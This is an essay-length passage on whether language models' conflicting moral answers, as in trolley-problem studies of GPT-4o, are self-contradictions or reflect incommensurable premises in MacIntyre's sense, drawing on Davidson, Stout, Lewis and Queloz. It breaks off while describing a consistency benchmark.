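# Contradictory verdicts and incommensurable premises in language models' moral answers

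## What contradiction is, and what MacIntyre meant by incommensurability

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Many people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on these models, about right and wrong. A model's answer to the same question can be that an act is right in one conversation and that it is wrong in the next.

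The trolley problem gives a clear example. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever, which diverts it onto a siding where it will kill one person. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever, using identical wording and a fresh request each time. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time. Most of the other answers avoided a clear yes or no.

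A result like this has two possible explanations. The model may be contradicting itself, in which case at least one of its answers is a mistake. Or each answer may follow from a respectable moral premise. Someone who thinks we should minimise harm will pull the lever, while someone who thinks individuals have rights that nobody may override can refuse to, and both may reason well from their premises. If no standard that both accept can rank those premises, they are incommensurable in the sense the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre used in *After Virtue* (1981). If the model contradicts itself, repairing it means finding the wrong answer and correcting it, but if the premises are incommensurable, there may be no agreed way to say which answer is wrong.

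The GPT-4o figures cannot show which diagnosis is correct, because Pfeffer and colleagues asked only for a yes or no and the number of people who would die, so the answers contain no premises to inspect. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an earlier experiment that did collect reasons. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it in several wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. The researchers then showed these arguments to people who had to judge a trolley case. When the only way to stop the trolley was to push a large stranger off a bridge, the advice reversed the majority's judgment. Yet 80% of the participants believed that they would have judged the same way without the advice.

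### Verdicts, premises and contradictions

A verdict is a judgment that a particular act is right, wrong, required or permissible, such as "you should pull the lever". A premise is a statement that an argument assumes without proving, such as "it is always better to save more lives". An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are true.

Validity concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, this argument is valid: all lies are wrong; telling a sick friend that he looks well is a lie; so telling him that is wrong. Nobody can accept both premises and consistently deny the conclusion. A reader who thinks some lies are fine has to reject the first premise, but the argument is still valid.

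A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true when their terms have the same sense. Moral words make contradictions harder to spot. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duties, has separate symbols for obligatory, permissible and forbidden. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) draws on this kind of logic to look for contradictions in models' answers. On the usual definitions, an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden, and obligatory exactly when leaving it undone is forbidden. So "pulling the lever is permissible" contradicts "pulling the lever is forbidden", but not "leaving the lever alone is permissible", since both options may be open. GPT-4o's yes and no contradict each other if they meant "you must" and "you must not", but are compatible if they meant "you may" and "you don't have to".

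A shift in a word's meaning can have the same effect. "This lie is wrong by Kant's standard" and "this lie is right by a utilitarian's standard" can both be true. For this reason, Nokhiz and colleagues treat disagreement between ethical frameworks, or general theories of right action, as a normal and long-standing part of moral philosophy. They look for contradictions only among answers that a model gives within one framework. The three frameworks they use are deontology, which judges acts by rules and duties; utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being; and virtue ethics, which looks at the character of the person acting.

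### Why one model gives different answers

Some of the variation has nothing to do with morality. A model writes its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws an unlikely piece. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge early and reach opposite verdicts. This sampling noise caused GPT-4o's conflicting answers about the lever, since the prompt never changed.

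A model's answers vary across repeated runs only when its probabilities are split between answers. Pfeffer and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, again 1,000 times, about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and it never answered yes. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before replying, answered yes to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time.

The amount of noise depends on the model. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had four models assign blame in each post three times, with identical wording. GPT-4.1 gave differing verdicts on 3.9% of the posts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 6.2%, Qwen2.5-72B on 9.8% and DeepSeek V3 on 13.4%. Flipped verdicts are evidence that a prompt's wording matters only if they occur more often than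 this. Small edits, such as a change in the weather or an extra irrelevant sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, within the range of the noise. Retelling the same quarrel from another point of view flipped 24.3%, well outside that range.

Layout and choice of words can also move an answer in ways that no moral premise would explain. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models paired questions about the same course of action: do you approve of it, and do you oppose it? A respondent with a settled view should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extended reasoning switched off, leaned heavily towards no on both. On a scale where 1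 is the largest possible pull, Huang put the lean at 0.91, and attributed 0.70 of it to the word "no" and 0.21 to a preference for whichever option came last on the page. (For this model Huang had fewer usable answers than planned.)

A model that answers no when asked whether it approves of something, and no again when asked whether it opposes it, has not strictly contradicted itself, because it is possible to do neither. But if it answers no because it favours the word "no", it has not really given a verdict, and there is little point in asking which moral premise lies behind the answer. The question of incommensurable premises arises only for answers that pass these checks and come with reasons.

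### The three debates in *After Virtue*

MacIntyre was a Scottish-born philosopher who started out as a Marxist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, *After Virtue* grew out of his long search for an ethics that could rationally justify condemning Stalinism. He begins the second chapter by observing that public moral debates go on and on and seem unable to end. His three examples are debates about war, abortion, and equality versus freedom in health care and schooling.

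In the debate on war, a pacifist argues that a just war must do more good than harm and must distinguish combatants from non-combatants, and that no modern war can meet these conditions, so we should all be pacifists. An opponent answers that only deterrence keeps the peace, so a country must arm itself and be ready to fight, if necessary even a nuclear war. A third person condemns wars between great powers as purely destructive but defends wars of liberation as necessary to end exploitation.

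In the debate on health care and schooling, one side argues from justice that every citizen should have an equal opportunity to develop his or her talents, so the state must provide both services out of taxation and abolish private schools and private medical practice. The other side argues from freedom that people have a right to make only the contracts they choose. Doctors and patients, and teachers and parents, must therefore be free to deal with one another on their own terms, without even professional licensing. MacIntyre returns to justice late in the book through two American philosophers, John Rawls and Robert Nozick. According to the *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre*, he reads Rawls as taking it as axiomatic that the greatest benefit should go to the least advantaged, and Nozick that people justly hold whatever they justly acquired.

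The abortion debate shows the structure best because its arguments are short enough to write out in full. MacIntyre claims that all his examples are valid or easy to expand into valid arguments. The premises below that connect morality with the law are expansions of this kind.

The argument from rights:

1. Every person has a right to decide, without coercion, what happens to her own body.
2. Early in a pregnancy, the embryo is essentially part of the mother's body.
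3. Whatever a person has a right to decide in this way is morally permissible, and the law ought to allow it.
4. Therefore abortion early in a pregnancy is morally permissible, and the law ought to allow it.

The argument from the Golden Rule:

1. I cannot will that my mother had aborted me, except perhaps if the embryo was dead or gravely damaged.
2. If I cannot will that someone had done a thing to me, I cannot consistently grant people a general right to do it to others.
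3. Therefore I cannot consistently grant mothers a general right to abortion.

The argument from murder:

1. Taking an innocent life is murder, and murder is wrong.
2. An embryo is an identifiable individual, and its life is innocent.
3. Abortion takes the embryo's life.
4. The law ought to prohibit murder.
5. Therefore abortion is wrong, and the law ought to prohibit it.

Each of these arguments is valid. Yet the argument from rights concludes that abortion is permissible and the argument from murder concludes that it is wrong, and those verdicts contradict each other. (The Golden Rule argument also denies the mother a general right to abortion, but MacIntyre points out that it does not commit anyone to a legal ban.) When two valid arguments have contradictory conclusions, at least one of their premises must be false, but logic alone does not determine which.

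So the dispute has to be about the premises. Part of it concerns whether an embryo is part of the mother's body or a separate individual. More embryology would probably not help, since both sides can agree on every fact about an embryo's development and still differ on what counts as a separate life. The deeper difficulty is deciding which principle takes priority. Most people accept both "people have rights over their own bodies" and "murder is wrong", which do not contradict each other but come into conflict in a case like this one.

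### What the debates have in common

MacIntyre thinks nobody can show which of the rival premises should prevail in a way that the other side would have to accept. We have, he writes, "no rational way of weighing the claims of one as against another". He calls this conceptual incommensurability, adapting a term from the philosophy of science, where Thomas Kuhn had used it of rival theories. Each premise relies on a different kind of moral concept. Justice and innocence conflict with success and survival in the war debate, rights conflict with the demand that a principle apply to everyone alike in the abortion debate, and equality conflicts with liberty in the debate on schools and medicine.

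The two sides lack a shared standard, a rule or measure that both accept and that decides between them. People who disagree about the length of a table can measure it, but people who disagree about abortion can only trace their conclusions back to their premises and then repeat those premises to each other. MacIntyre thinks the same problem arises within a single person. If I have no good reason to offer an opponent, it seems that I had none when I made up my own mind, and that my position rests on some non-rational decision.

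People nevertheless conduct these debates as if reason could settle them. MacIntyre explains this second feature with two ways of backing up an order. If an officer tells a soldier to do something "because I wish it", the soldier has a reason to obey only because of who is speaking. If the officer says "because it is your duty", the reason is good or bad whoever gives it. Moral arguments are of this impersonal kind, since they appeal to standards of justice or duty that would hold regardless of anyone's wishes. Modern moral disagreement therefore seems paradoxical to MacIntyre, because it quickly collapses into assertion and counter-assertion, yet almost everyone who takes part presents it as rational argument.

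The last common feature is that the premises have very different historical origins. MacIntyre traces the pacifist's idea of justice to Aristotle's account of the virtues, the case for deterrence through Bismarck and Clausewitz to Machiavelli, and the idea of liberation to Marx and, further back, Fichte. In the abortion debate he finds Locke behind the appeal to rights, Kant behind the Golden Rule argument and Thomas Aquinas behind the appeal to moral law. The case for equal provision owes something to Rousseau and the English philosopher T. H. Green, and the case for free contract to Adam Smith. He warns that a list of great names can mislead, because these ideas belonged to whole cultures and philosophers put only part of them into words.

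### The hypothesis of lost traditions

The mixed origins of the premises lend support to the book's main hypothesis, which MacIntyre introduces in the opening chapter with a thought experiment. Rioters destroy laboratories and books, and a new government abolishes science teaching. Generations later, people try to revive science from half-chapters, single pages and instruments whose use nobody remembers. They argue about relativity and phlogiston and use words like "mass" and "neutrino", but they have lost the theories and practices that gave the words their point. To them, the choice between rival scientific premises would seem to be one that no further argument could support. MacIntyre suggests that our moral language is in this state. We have inherited words such as "duty", "virtue" and "justice" without most of the theory and practice they once belonged to. On this account, the abortion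 debate cannot end because its premises are remnants of different traditions and have lost the contexts that once gave them authority. He did not conclude that all traditions are equally good, and later argued that one tradition can defeat another even without neutral standards.

MacIntyre immediately considers a simpler explanation. Emotivism is the doctrine that moral judgments only express preferences or feelings. If it is true, moral arguments could never be settled in any age, and there is no loss to explain. He raises three objections to it as a theory of what moral sentences mean. First, emotivists have to say which feelings moral judgments express, and "feelings of moral approval" is circular. Second, they treat "this is good" as roughly the same as "I approve of this", although the force of a personal preference depends on who has it and the force of a moral reason does not. Third,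 expressing a feeling is something a speaker does with a sentence on a particular occasion. In an example MacIntyre borrows from Gilbert Ryle, an angry schoolmaster vents his temper by shouting that seven times seven equals forty-nine, which has no bearing on what the sentence means. MacIntyre finds it more plausible that emotivism describes how people now use moral language, whatever the words mean.

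### Other senses of "incommensurable"

Philosophers also apply "incommensurable" to things other than rival premises, and they do not always distinguish the senses. For example, Koons writes in *Incommensurability, Incomparability and Prudence* that a thesis about the "incommensurability or incomparability" of different forms of value is at the core of New Natural Law theory, a modern school that builds on Aquinas.

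The oldest sense of "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry, where two lengths are incommensurable if no unit fits a whole number of times into both. The side and diagonal of a square are an example. If some unit fitted *p* times into the diagonal and *q* times into the side, Pythagoras's theorem would give *p*² = 2*q*². But the prime factor 2 occurs an even number of times in *p*² and an odd number of times in 2*q*², so no such whole numbers exist. The diagonal is still clearly longer than the side, so things can be easy to rank even when they lack a common unit.

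Incomparable options, where neither is better and they are not equally good, are harder to deal with. Suppose a student cannot rank a career in medicine against one in music. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary for doctors would make medicine the better choice. The student may well still be unable to rank them with the higher salary, and tests for incomparable options check for this reaction.

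In that example, one person has one set of values, and the difficulty lies in the options she has to choose between. MacIntyre's notion is about the premises from which people argue, and it can apply even when each person finds the options easy to rank. His pacifist is sure that disarming is better than rearming, and the believer in deterrence is equally sure of the opposite. They lack a standard, acceptable to both, for deciding whose premises to use.

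## How the two conditions overlap, and whether the distinction holds

The abortion debate involves both contradictory verdicts and incommensurable premises. A speaker who gives contradictory verdicts on abortion still contradicts himself, even if the premises behind those verdicts are incommensurable.

### The formal relation

Call the two sets of premises G₁ and G₂, and let v stand for a verdict, say "abortion early in a pregnancy is permissible". The sign ⊢ means that the premises on its left prove the statement on its right. In a debate of MacIntyre's kind:

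G₁ ⊢ v

G₂ ⊢ not-v

Adding premises to a valid argument never makes it invalid, so the two sets of premises combined prove both v and not-v. Anyone who asserts every premise in both sets has therefore contradicted themselves, even if each set is consistent on its own and they have never stated the two verdicts together.

If G₁ and G₂ are also incommensurable, the two proofs don't change, so v and not-v still contradict each other. Incommensurability explains why nobody can settle the contradiction, because the parties must reject some premise but have no common way of choosing which.

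Either condition can occur without the other. Two accountants who get different totals from the same receipts contradict each other, but they can settle the disagreement by adding up the receipts again. A utilitarian and a Kantian both condemn torturing a prisoner for fun, although they may have no common way to rank their premises. Agreement on verdicts therefore doesn't prove that people share a standard.

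The relation holds only for premises strong enough to prove a verdict. "It is always right to save more lives" proves that you should pull the trolley lever, while "Saving lives counts in favour of an act" proves only that there is a reason to pull it. Someone who thinks that both lives and rights count has a hard decision to make, but has not contradicted himself. In ordinary speech people often leave out "other things being equal", so it can be unclear which kind of premise they mean.

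### When a word changes its meaning

The verdicts may also only seem to conflict, because a word means something different in each, in which case both can be right. For example, a follower of Rawls may call an inheritance tax just, meaning that it helps the least advantaged most, while a follower of Nozick may deny that it is just, meaning that it takes what people justly hold.

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis offers a way to describe such cases. Strictly speaking, an ambiguous sentence is neither true nor false until we say which meaning we intend. Until then, it can only be "true on some disambiguation", meaning true on at least one of its possible readings. "The tax is just" may be true on the Rawlsian reading and false on the other.

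Mixing the readings of "just" can lead to absurd conclusions. For example, we might accept "either the tax is just or the moon is made of cheese" because the tax is just in Rawls's sense, and then accept "the tax is not just" because it is unjust in Nozick's sense. We could then conclude that the moon is made of cheese. The argument has a valid form, and we had some reason to accept each premise, but the reasons rely on different meanings of "just".

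Logic teachers tell their students to fix the meaning of every word first. Lewis imagines a pessimist who replies that ambiguity, taken to include vagueness, is everywhere, so we have no unambiguous language in which to fix meanings. Lewis answers that we only need to remove enough ambiguity for each sentence to be true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them. He leaves open whether we can always do this in perplexing subjects.

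We can ask each follower whether Parliament should levy the tax, without using the word "just". If one says yes and the other no, they disagree about more than what "just" means. If Nozick's follower says "yes, levy it, though I wouldn't call it just", most of the conflict was verbal.

### Four combinations

Suppose a hospital has one donor liver and two patients who need it. Ana is 30, joined the waiting list last month and would probably gain thirty years of life. Boris is 60, has waited for a year and would gain ten. Some of the doctors think a liver should go where it adds the most years. Others think it should go to whoever has waited longest. Every day for a month, one doctor gives a chatbot the same facts and asks who must get the liver.

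The hospital may have a rule, which both groups of doctors accept, that waiting time decides only between patients who would gain about the same number of years. That rule is a shared standard, and under it Ana gets the liver. Or the hospital may have no such rule, and no other standard that both groups would accept for deciding who gets the liver.

| | Shared standard (the rule gives Ana the liver) | No shared standard |
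|---|---|---|
| **Same answer every day** | "Ana" is right by the rule. "Boris" is wrong every day, and the rule shows it. | The chatbot has taken one side. It can offer the other side no reason that they would have to accept. |
| **Answer changes from day to day** | Every "Boris" is a mistake that the doctors can identify and correct. | "Ana must get it" and "Boris must get it" cannot both be true, but neither group can show the other which is wrong. |

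Contradiction and incommensurability occur together when the chatbot's answer changes and the doctors have no shared standard. But a changing answer doesn't show that a shared standard is missing. A chatbot that tossed a coin would change its answer whether or not the hospital had a rule. To find out whether the doctors share a standard, we have to look at the premises and at what the people who hold them accept.

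The lack of a shared standard is easy to miss when answers are steady, because they don't contradict each other. MacIntyre's pacifist never wavers about rearmament, but he and his opponents share no standard for settling the question. Steady answers are therefore no evidence that a moral question has been settled.

### Why arbitrary verdicts can pass every consistency test

A consistency test compares a model's answers with one another, so a model can pass by being reliably wrong. For example, a chatbot that always gives a liver to the patient who would gain the most years could pass even if that rule is wrong. It could choose the same patient however the doctor words the question, give opposite answers to "should Ana get it?" and "should Ana be refused it?", and never prefer Ana to Boris, Boris to Clara and Clara to Ana.

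A second chatbot that reversed every one of these choices would always give the liver to the patient who would gain the fewest years. Its choices would be just as stable under rewording, its answers to opposite questions would still be opposite, and its ranking would contain no cycles if the first chatbot's ranking contained none. It would therefore pass every consistency test that the first chatbot passes, though few doctors would want it allocating livers.

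A tester can fail the second chatbot only by applying an outside moral standard, such as the view that more years of life are better than fewer. This is easy when everyone accepts the standard, but when the premises are incommensurable, people dispute the standard.

Some consistency tests already include part of such a standard. A tester who swaps the patients' names and counts a changed verdict as a fault assumes that names make no moral difference, which is uncontroversial. But if she changes how long the patients have waited, doctors who care about waiting time will think the verdict should change. The results of a consistency test therefore depend partly on which details the tester treats as irrelevant.

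### Davidson's objection to untranslatable schemes

Everything so far assumes that the idea of incommensurability makes sense. The best-known argument that it may not is in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, by the philosopher Donald Davidson (1974). He argues against the claim that people can have conceptual schemes, or systems of concepts, so different that nobody could translate between them. Davidson points out that Kuhn and his fellow philosopher of science Paul Feyerabend used "incommensurable" to mean "not intertranslatable". Since MacIntyre took the word from this debate, the argument seems to count against his view too.

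Davidson begins with complete failure of translation. Suppose that some creatures make noises, none of which we can translate, and someone calls the noises a language because they organise the creatures' world. Organising a world, like organising a closet, means arranging the things in it. If the creatures' language arranges things that we can also pick out, it shares many of our concepts, and we can translate a good deal of it.

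Another answer is that their language fits their experience. For Davidson, a theory that fits all the possible evidence is a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. Yet our best account of truth for a foreign language, the logician Alfred Tarski's, pairs each foreign sentence with a translation that states when it is true. Davidson thinks we cannot understand truth apart from translation, so the idea of a true but untranslatable scheme is empty.

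Davidson then turns to partial failure. A ketch and a yawl are similar two-masted boats. You see a ketch go by, and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If he has a clear view, the second explanation is better. In general we know only which sentences a speaker accepts, and that depends on both what he means and what he believes. We can start to separate the two only by assuming that he is right about most things, which philosophers call the principle of charity. Disagreement makes sense only against a large background of agreement. Even then, Davidson argues, no principle or evidence can force us to say that a remaining difference lies in someone's beliefs rather than his concepts.

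The argument about complete failure of translation does not apply to the incommensurability described in *After Virtue*, because people who argue about abortion understand one another well enough but lack a standard for ranking their premises. Contradiction requires translation, since without it we could not say that two verdicts use their words in the same sense.

Davidson's remark about beliefs and concepts is a more serious problem for the distinction, because it applies to the word "just". We can say that followers of Rawls and Nozick disagree about what justice is, or that they use "just" for different things. If Davidson is right, there may be no fact that makes one description correct, in which case there is no sharp line between contradiction and equivocation. It still helps to ask whether Parliament should levy the tax, because speakers agree much more about how to use "should levy"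 than "just", so we have more shared ground for interpreting their answers.

### Stout's objection and its critics

Jeffrey Stout, an American scholar of religion, turned Davidson's argument against MacIntyre in *Ethics after Babel* (1988). As Quirk explains in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, Stout reasons that if we can translate between two moral vocabularies, their users must agree about a great deal. So nobody can know in advance that one of their disagreements is beyond resolution, and MacIntyre is not justified in calling the modern predicament hopeless. Stout thinks that liberal societies have a "thin consensus", made up of moral platitudes and a widely understood language of human rights. When this consensus is not enough, people can extend their moral vocabulary by borrowing from one another. He calls this bricolage, French for making what you need out of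 odds and ends.

The anthropologist James Laidlaw gives some support to the complaint about hopelessness in *Can We Be Both Modern and Virtuous?* (2016). He thinks MacIntyre's hostility to the modern world leads him to abandon his own best ideas when he describes modern societies, so that virtue looks impossible in them.

Quirk accepts most of Stout's case against relativism but denies that a thin consensus is enough. Suppose everyone agrees that you may not do evil to promote good, and someone appeals to this principle to condemn a terrorist attack on an unjust regime. The attacker's defender can accept the principle and reply that killing people who passively support tyranny is not evil. To settle the dispute, the two need either more specific shared principles or a shared skill in applying the general ones. One of Quirk's examples of a specific principle is that abortion after the first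 three months is wrong unless something outweighs the objection. Davidson's argument does not guarantee that two people will share enough of these principles or this skill, which depends on the people and the dispute.

In the *London Review of Books*' review of *Ethics after Babel*, the Kantian philosopher Alan Donagan attacks Stout's comparison of disagreement about abortion to disagreement among cosmologists about the origin of the universe. Stout had compared them because neither seems impossible to resolve by rational means. Donagan replies that cosmologists share their physics and lack observations, whereas both sides of the abortion dispute think they already have the principles they need, so they are not waiting for new facts. Bricolage can't help either, because a patchwork of the two sides' principles would contain contrary principles.

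This is the formal relation again. The pooled premises are inconsistent, so anyone who combines them has to drop at least one and needs a reason for choosing which. Donagan still thinks reason can settle moral questions. He believes we can test a whole moral system by how well it makes sense of practical thinking, much as physicists tested Newton's mechanics by how well it made sense of motion. If both sides of a dispute accepted that test, they would have a shared standard.

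Stout is right that nobody can prove in advance that two sides will never find a shared standard. The most anyone can show is that the standards they now accept do not rank their premises. MacIntyre's complaint in *After Virtue* is also about the present state of our culture. So incommensurability is best read as a claim about particular people at a particular time, and it would end if they came to accept even one standard that ranked their premises.

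### MacIntyre's replies

MacIntyre argued against Davidson in the chapter "Tradition and Translation" of *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). Davidson treats understanding other people as a matter of translating their sentences into ours. MacIntyre points out that children learn a language without translating it from anything. An adult can do something similar by living among the speakers of a rival tradition and learning its language as a "second first language". Such a person can recognise that a sentence in one of her languages has no translation in the other. Because she understands the sentence, she knows that it is speech even though it can't be translated.

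One of his examples is a city in Northern Ireland whose Irish name, Doire Columcille, means Saint Columba's oak grove and links the city to a history that begins with the saint. The name "Londonderry" goes back to the English settlement of the seventeenth century. A map-maker can swap one name for the other, but anyone at home in both communities knows that this changes what the speaker is claiming.

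Davidson's answer is that the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf used English to explain what he thought English could not express about the Hopi language. MacIntyre has also just explained the two names in English. MacIntyre can reply that explaining a word's associations is not the same as translating it, and that a language which absorbs enough such explanations becomes a different language. I doubt either can refute the other here, but the case for incommensurable premises does not depend on who is right, since people can share a language and still lack a shared standard.

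MacIntyre's other reply concerns the relativist worry that if two traditions share no standard, neither can ever show the other to be wrong. He had worked on this problem before *After Virtue*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates the start of his mature work to a 1977 essay on what he called epistemological crises.

A tradition enters such a crisis when it stops making progress by its own standards. Its old questions remain unanswered, and its usual methods only expose new incoherences. Sometimes its members find a way out by inventing new concepts that solve the old problems, explain why the tradition had been stuck, and preserve some continuity with its earlier beliefs. At other times they learn a rival tradition well enough to see that it can solve their problems and explain why their own tradition was bound to fail. If that explanation is convincing by their own standards, they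 have good reason to admit that the rival is superior. MacIntyre's model in the 1977 essay is Galileo's victory over the late medieval view of nature, which had difficulties that its own defenders could recognise.

Premises are incommensurable when the two sides accept no common standard for judging between them. In a crisis, however, the losing side fails by its own standards, which the winning side need not share. One set of premises can therefore defeat another even when the two are incommensurable.

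MacIntyre does not guarantee that a crisis will occur. Two traditions can coexist for centuries without either failing by its own standards, and their dispute then goes unresolved. The process also needs people who belong to a tradition, remember its problems and care whether it solves them. The two groups of doctors might qualify, but it is much less clear that a chatbot would.

### Queloz: what if moral truth is not a system?

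The objections so far concern disagreement between people, but moral truths themselves may also fail to fit together. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, by the philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025), starts from a 2024 remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei said that true things connect in a "relatively simple web of truth" and that lies do not fit into it. If Amodei is right, a model could correct errors in its training text by looking for claims that fit together.

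In geography, "Paris is west of Prague" implies that Prague is east of Paris, so anyone who accepts the first and denies the second has made a mistake. Queloz argues that morality may not work like this if value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams are right. They think that there are several distinct values, which conflict by their nature, as truthfulness can conflict with kindness. They also think that we have no common scale for weighing one value against another and no general rule that always puts one first.

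Queloz distinguishes two forms of conflict. In one, a single act has features that count for and against it. For example, in light of honesty I ought to tell my friend the truth, but in light of kindness I ought not to. In the other, I ought to do each of two things but cannot do both, as when I have promised the same evening to two people. If two of my beliefs about geography conflict, I should be less confident in both until I find the error. In these moral cases, Queloz argues, I need not become less confident in either belief. I have to judge which matters more in the situation, and the belief I don't act on remains as regret, or as a reason to apologise or make amends.

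Whether these conflicts are contradictions depends on how we write them down. "In light of honesty I ought to" and "in light of kindness I ought not to" don't contradict each other, because each verdict is tied to a different value. The case of the two promises yields a contradiction only with the help of two further principles:

1. I ought to keep the first promise.
2. I ought to keep the second promise.
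3. If I ought to do each of two things, I ought to do both.
4. If I ought to do something, I can do it.
5. I cannot do both.

Together, 1, 2 and 3 imply that I ought to do both. By 4, I can do both, which contradicts 5. Kantians keep 4 and conclude that one of the obligations was never real, while Williams suggested giving up 3. Neither response requires accepting that a statement and its negation are both true, which Lewis thinks is impossible. Queloz describes truths about value as inconsistent, but his examples support the weaker claim that true statements about what we ought to do can favor incompatible actions and leave a remainder whichever way we decide.

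Even the weaker claim matters for anyone who wants to train inconsistency out of a model. Queloz mentions a 2024 project in which researchers extracted moral requirements from a language model and filtered them for consistency. If pluralists are right, the filter removed true requirements. He has more sympathy for Kaleido, a model that lists conflicting considerations. Given a case such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it can name both honesty and the friend's well-being and mark whether each supports or opposes the act. But Kaleido learned from examples that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote, so its relevance scores measure roughly how likely GPT-4 was to mention a value, and Queloz denies that they measure the value's importance.

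A model's moral answers can contradict each other even if pluralism is true. Suppose a model calls a lie kind on Monday and dishonest on Tuesday. Both descriptions may be true, so a test should not mark the pair as an error. But if the model concludes on Monday that you must tell the lie, all things considered, and on Tuesday that you must not, it contradicts itself. Pluralists think reaching a final verdict takes judgment, but two opposite verdicts on the same case cannot both be right.

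Queloz allows final decisions to vary from person to person. Someone choosing between philosophy and consulting may have to discover what matters most to her, and another person with the same prospects could rightly choose differently. So a model that gave opposite advice to two users with different priorities might not be wrong either time. This defence doesn't apply to GPT-4o's answers about the trolley lever, because the prompts were identical and contained nothing about the person asking.

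Utilitarians and Kantians reject the pluralist picture. Utilitarians say that all the apparent values are versions of one value, so every conflict has an answer in principle. Queloz replies that our values come from many traditions, an idea for which he cites MacIntyre, and that nobody should expect such a history to have produced a tidy system. That is a good reason to expect our moral beliefs to be untidy, but it doesn't show that moral truth is untidy unless there is nothing behind our moral practices for those beliefs to get right or wrong. Physics also has a messy history, but physicists can check their theories against the world. Williams and David Wiggins, whom Queloz quotes, argued that ethics has no such deeper level, and utilitarians will have to show that it does.

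### Does a model hold any premises?

The formal relation concerns someone who asserts both G₁ and G₂. A person who asserted G₁ last year and G₂ today may have changed his mind. With a chatbot, it is unclear whether anyone is asserting either one. A model learns from text by millions of people, including followers of Rawls and followers of Nozick, and can write in the manner of either, so its conflicting answers may reflect different views in that text rather than one speaker's self-contradiction.

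Queloz thinks that a model's inability to keep a consistent and coherent view undermines the impression that it has beliefs. He quotes Williams, who says that people whose beliefs change too often for internal reasons don't have beliefs at all, only "something like propositional moods". GPT-4o's answers to the lever question fit this description well, since they differed only because of sampling noise.

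Lewis suggests a different picture, in which a mind with inconsistent beliefs can be a set of fragments, each consistent on its own. He once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different parts of these beliefs in different situations and never put all three together. A statement counts as something he believed if it was true according to at least one fragment. So he believed each of the three statements but not all three joined by "and", because no single fragment contained them all. When he put them together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran northeast to southwest.

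In a postscript to *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis treats inconsistent stories similarly, by extracting several consistent stories from each. Conan Doyle, for instance, puts Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Readers can follow either version without concluding that everything is true in the world of Sherlock Holmes.

A model might be fragmented like this, reasoning about taxes from G₁ when the user talks about poverty and from G₂ when the user talks about property. Training could encourage this pattern. In the methods Queloz describes, people rate a model's answers and tend to mark down those that contradict themselves or what the raters believe, but they don't compare answers across conversations.

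In Lewis's account, the situation determines which fragment he uses, so a fragmented model should give steady answers to one prompt and different answers when the context changes. If its answers vary across runs of an identical prompt, that variation is noise. Moral fragments may be harder to repair than Lewis's beliefs about a street, which he could check against a map. If G₁ and G₂ are incommensurable, putting them side by side reveals the contradiction but gives no agreed way to remove it.

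We can avoid much of the question about belief by attributing premises to a conversation instead of to the model. If a chatbot writes that only the number of lives matters and then refuses to decide by counting lives, the conversation contains a contradiction whether or not the chatbot has a mind. To attribute the premise to the model, we would also need evidence that it recurs in other conversations and guides the verdicts there. Without that evidence, "the model holds incommensurable premises" may mean only that it has learned to repeat the arguments of people who do.

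## Experiments that reword the question

If a chatbot judges an act by what happened, it should reach the same verdict however the user words the question. Several research groups have built consistency tests on this idea. They write versions of a moral question that should all have the same answer, give each version to a model, and measure how much its answers change. The versions may differ in wording, language, answer format or length.

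Even if wording has no effect, sampling noise will produce some disagreement, and more of it when the model is more evenly split between yes and no. If a model answers yes with probability p to every version of a question, two of its answers will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5.

Rival premises can produce the same rate of disagreement. Suppose a second model starts from premises G₁ with probability p and otherwise from rival premises G₂. It always reasons correctly, reaching yes from G₁ and no from G₂. Two of its answers will also disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so counting verdicts can't distinguish the two models.

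A change in p after rewording doesn't show why p changed. Mentioning a patient's rights may change p by making arguments about rights more prominent. But rewording can also change p through a bias towards a particular word, such as the bias towards "no" that Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### A benchmark of 8,000 questions

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to write about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. (Without translations, there are 3,793 questions on 180 topics.) Some topics are controversial, such as euthanasia, and others are not, such as Thanksgiving. The researchers looked for four kinds of consistency:

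- across paraphrases, such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?";
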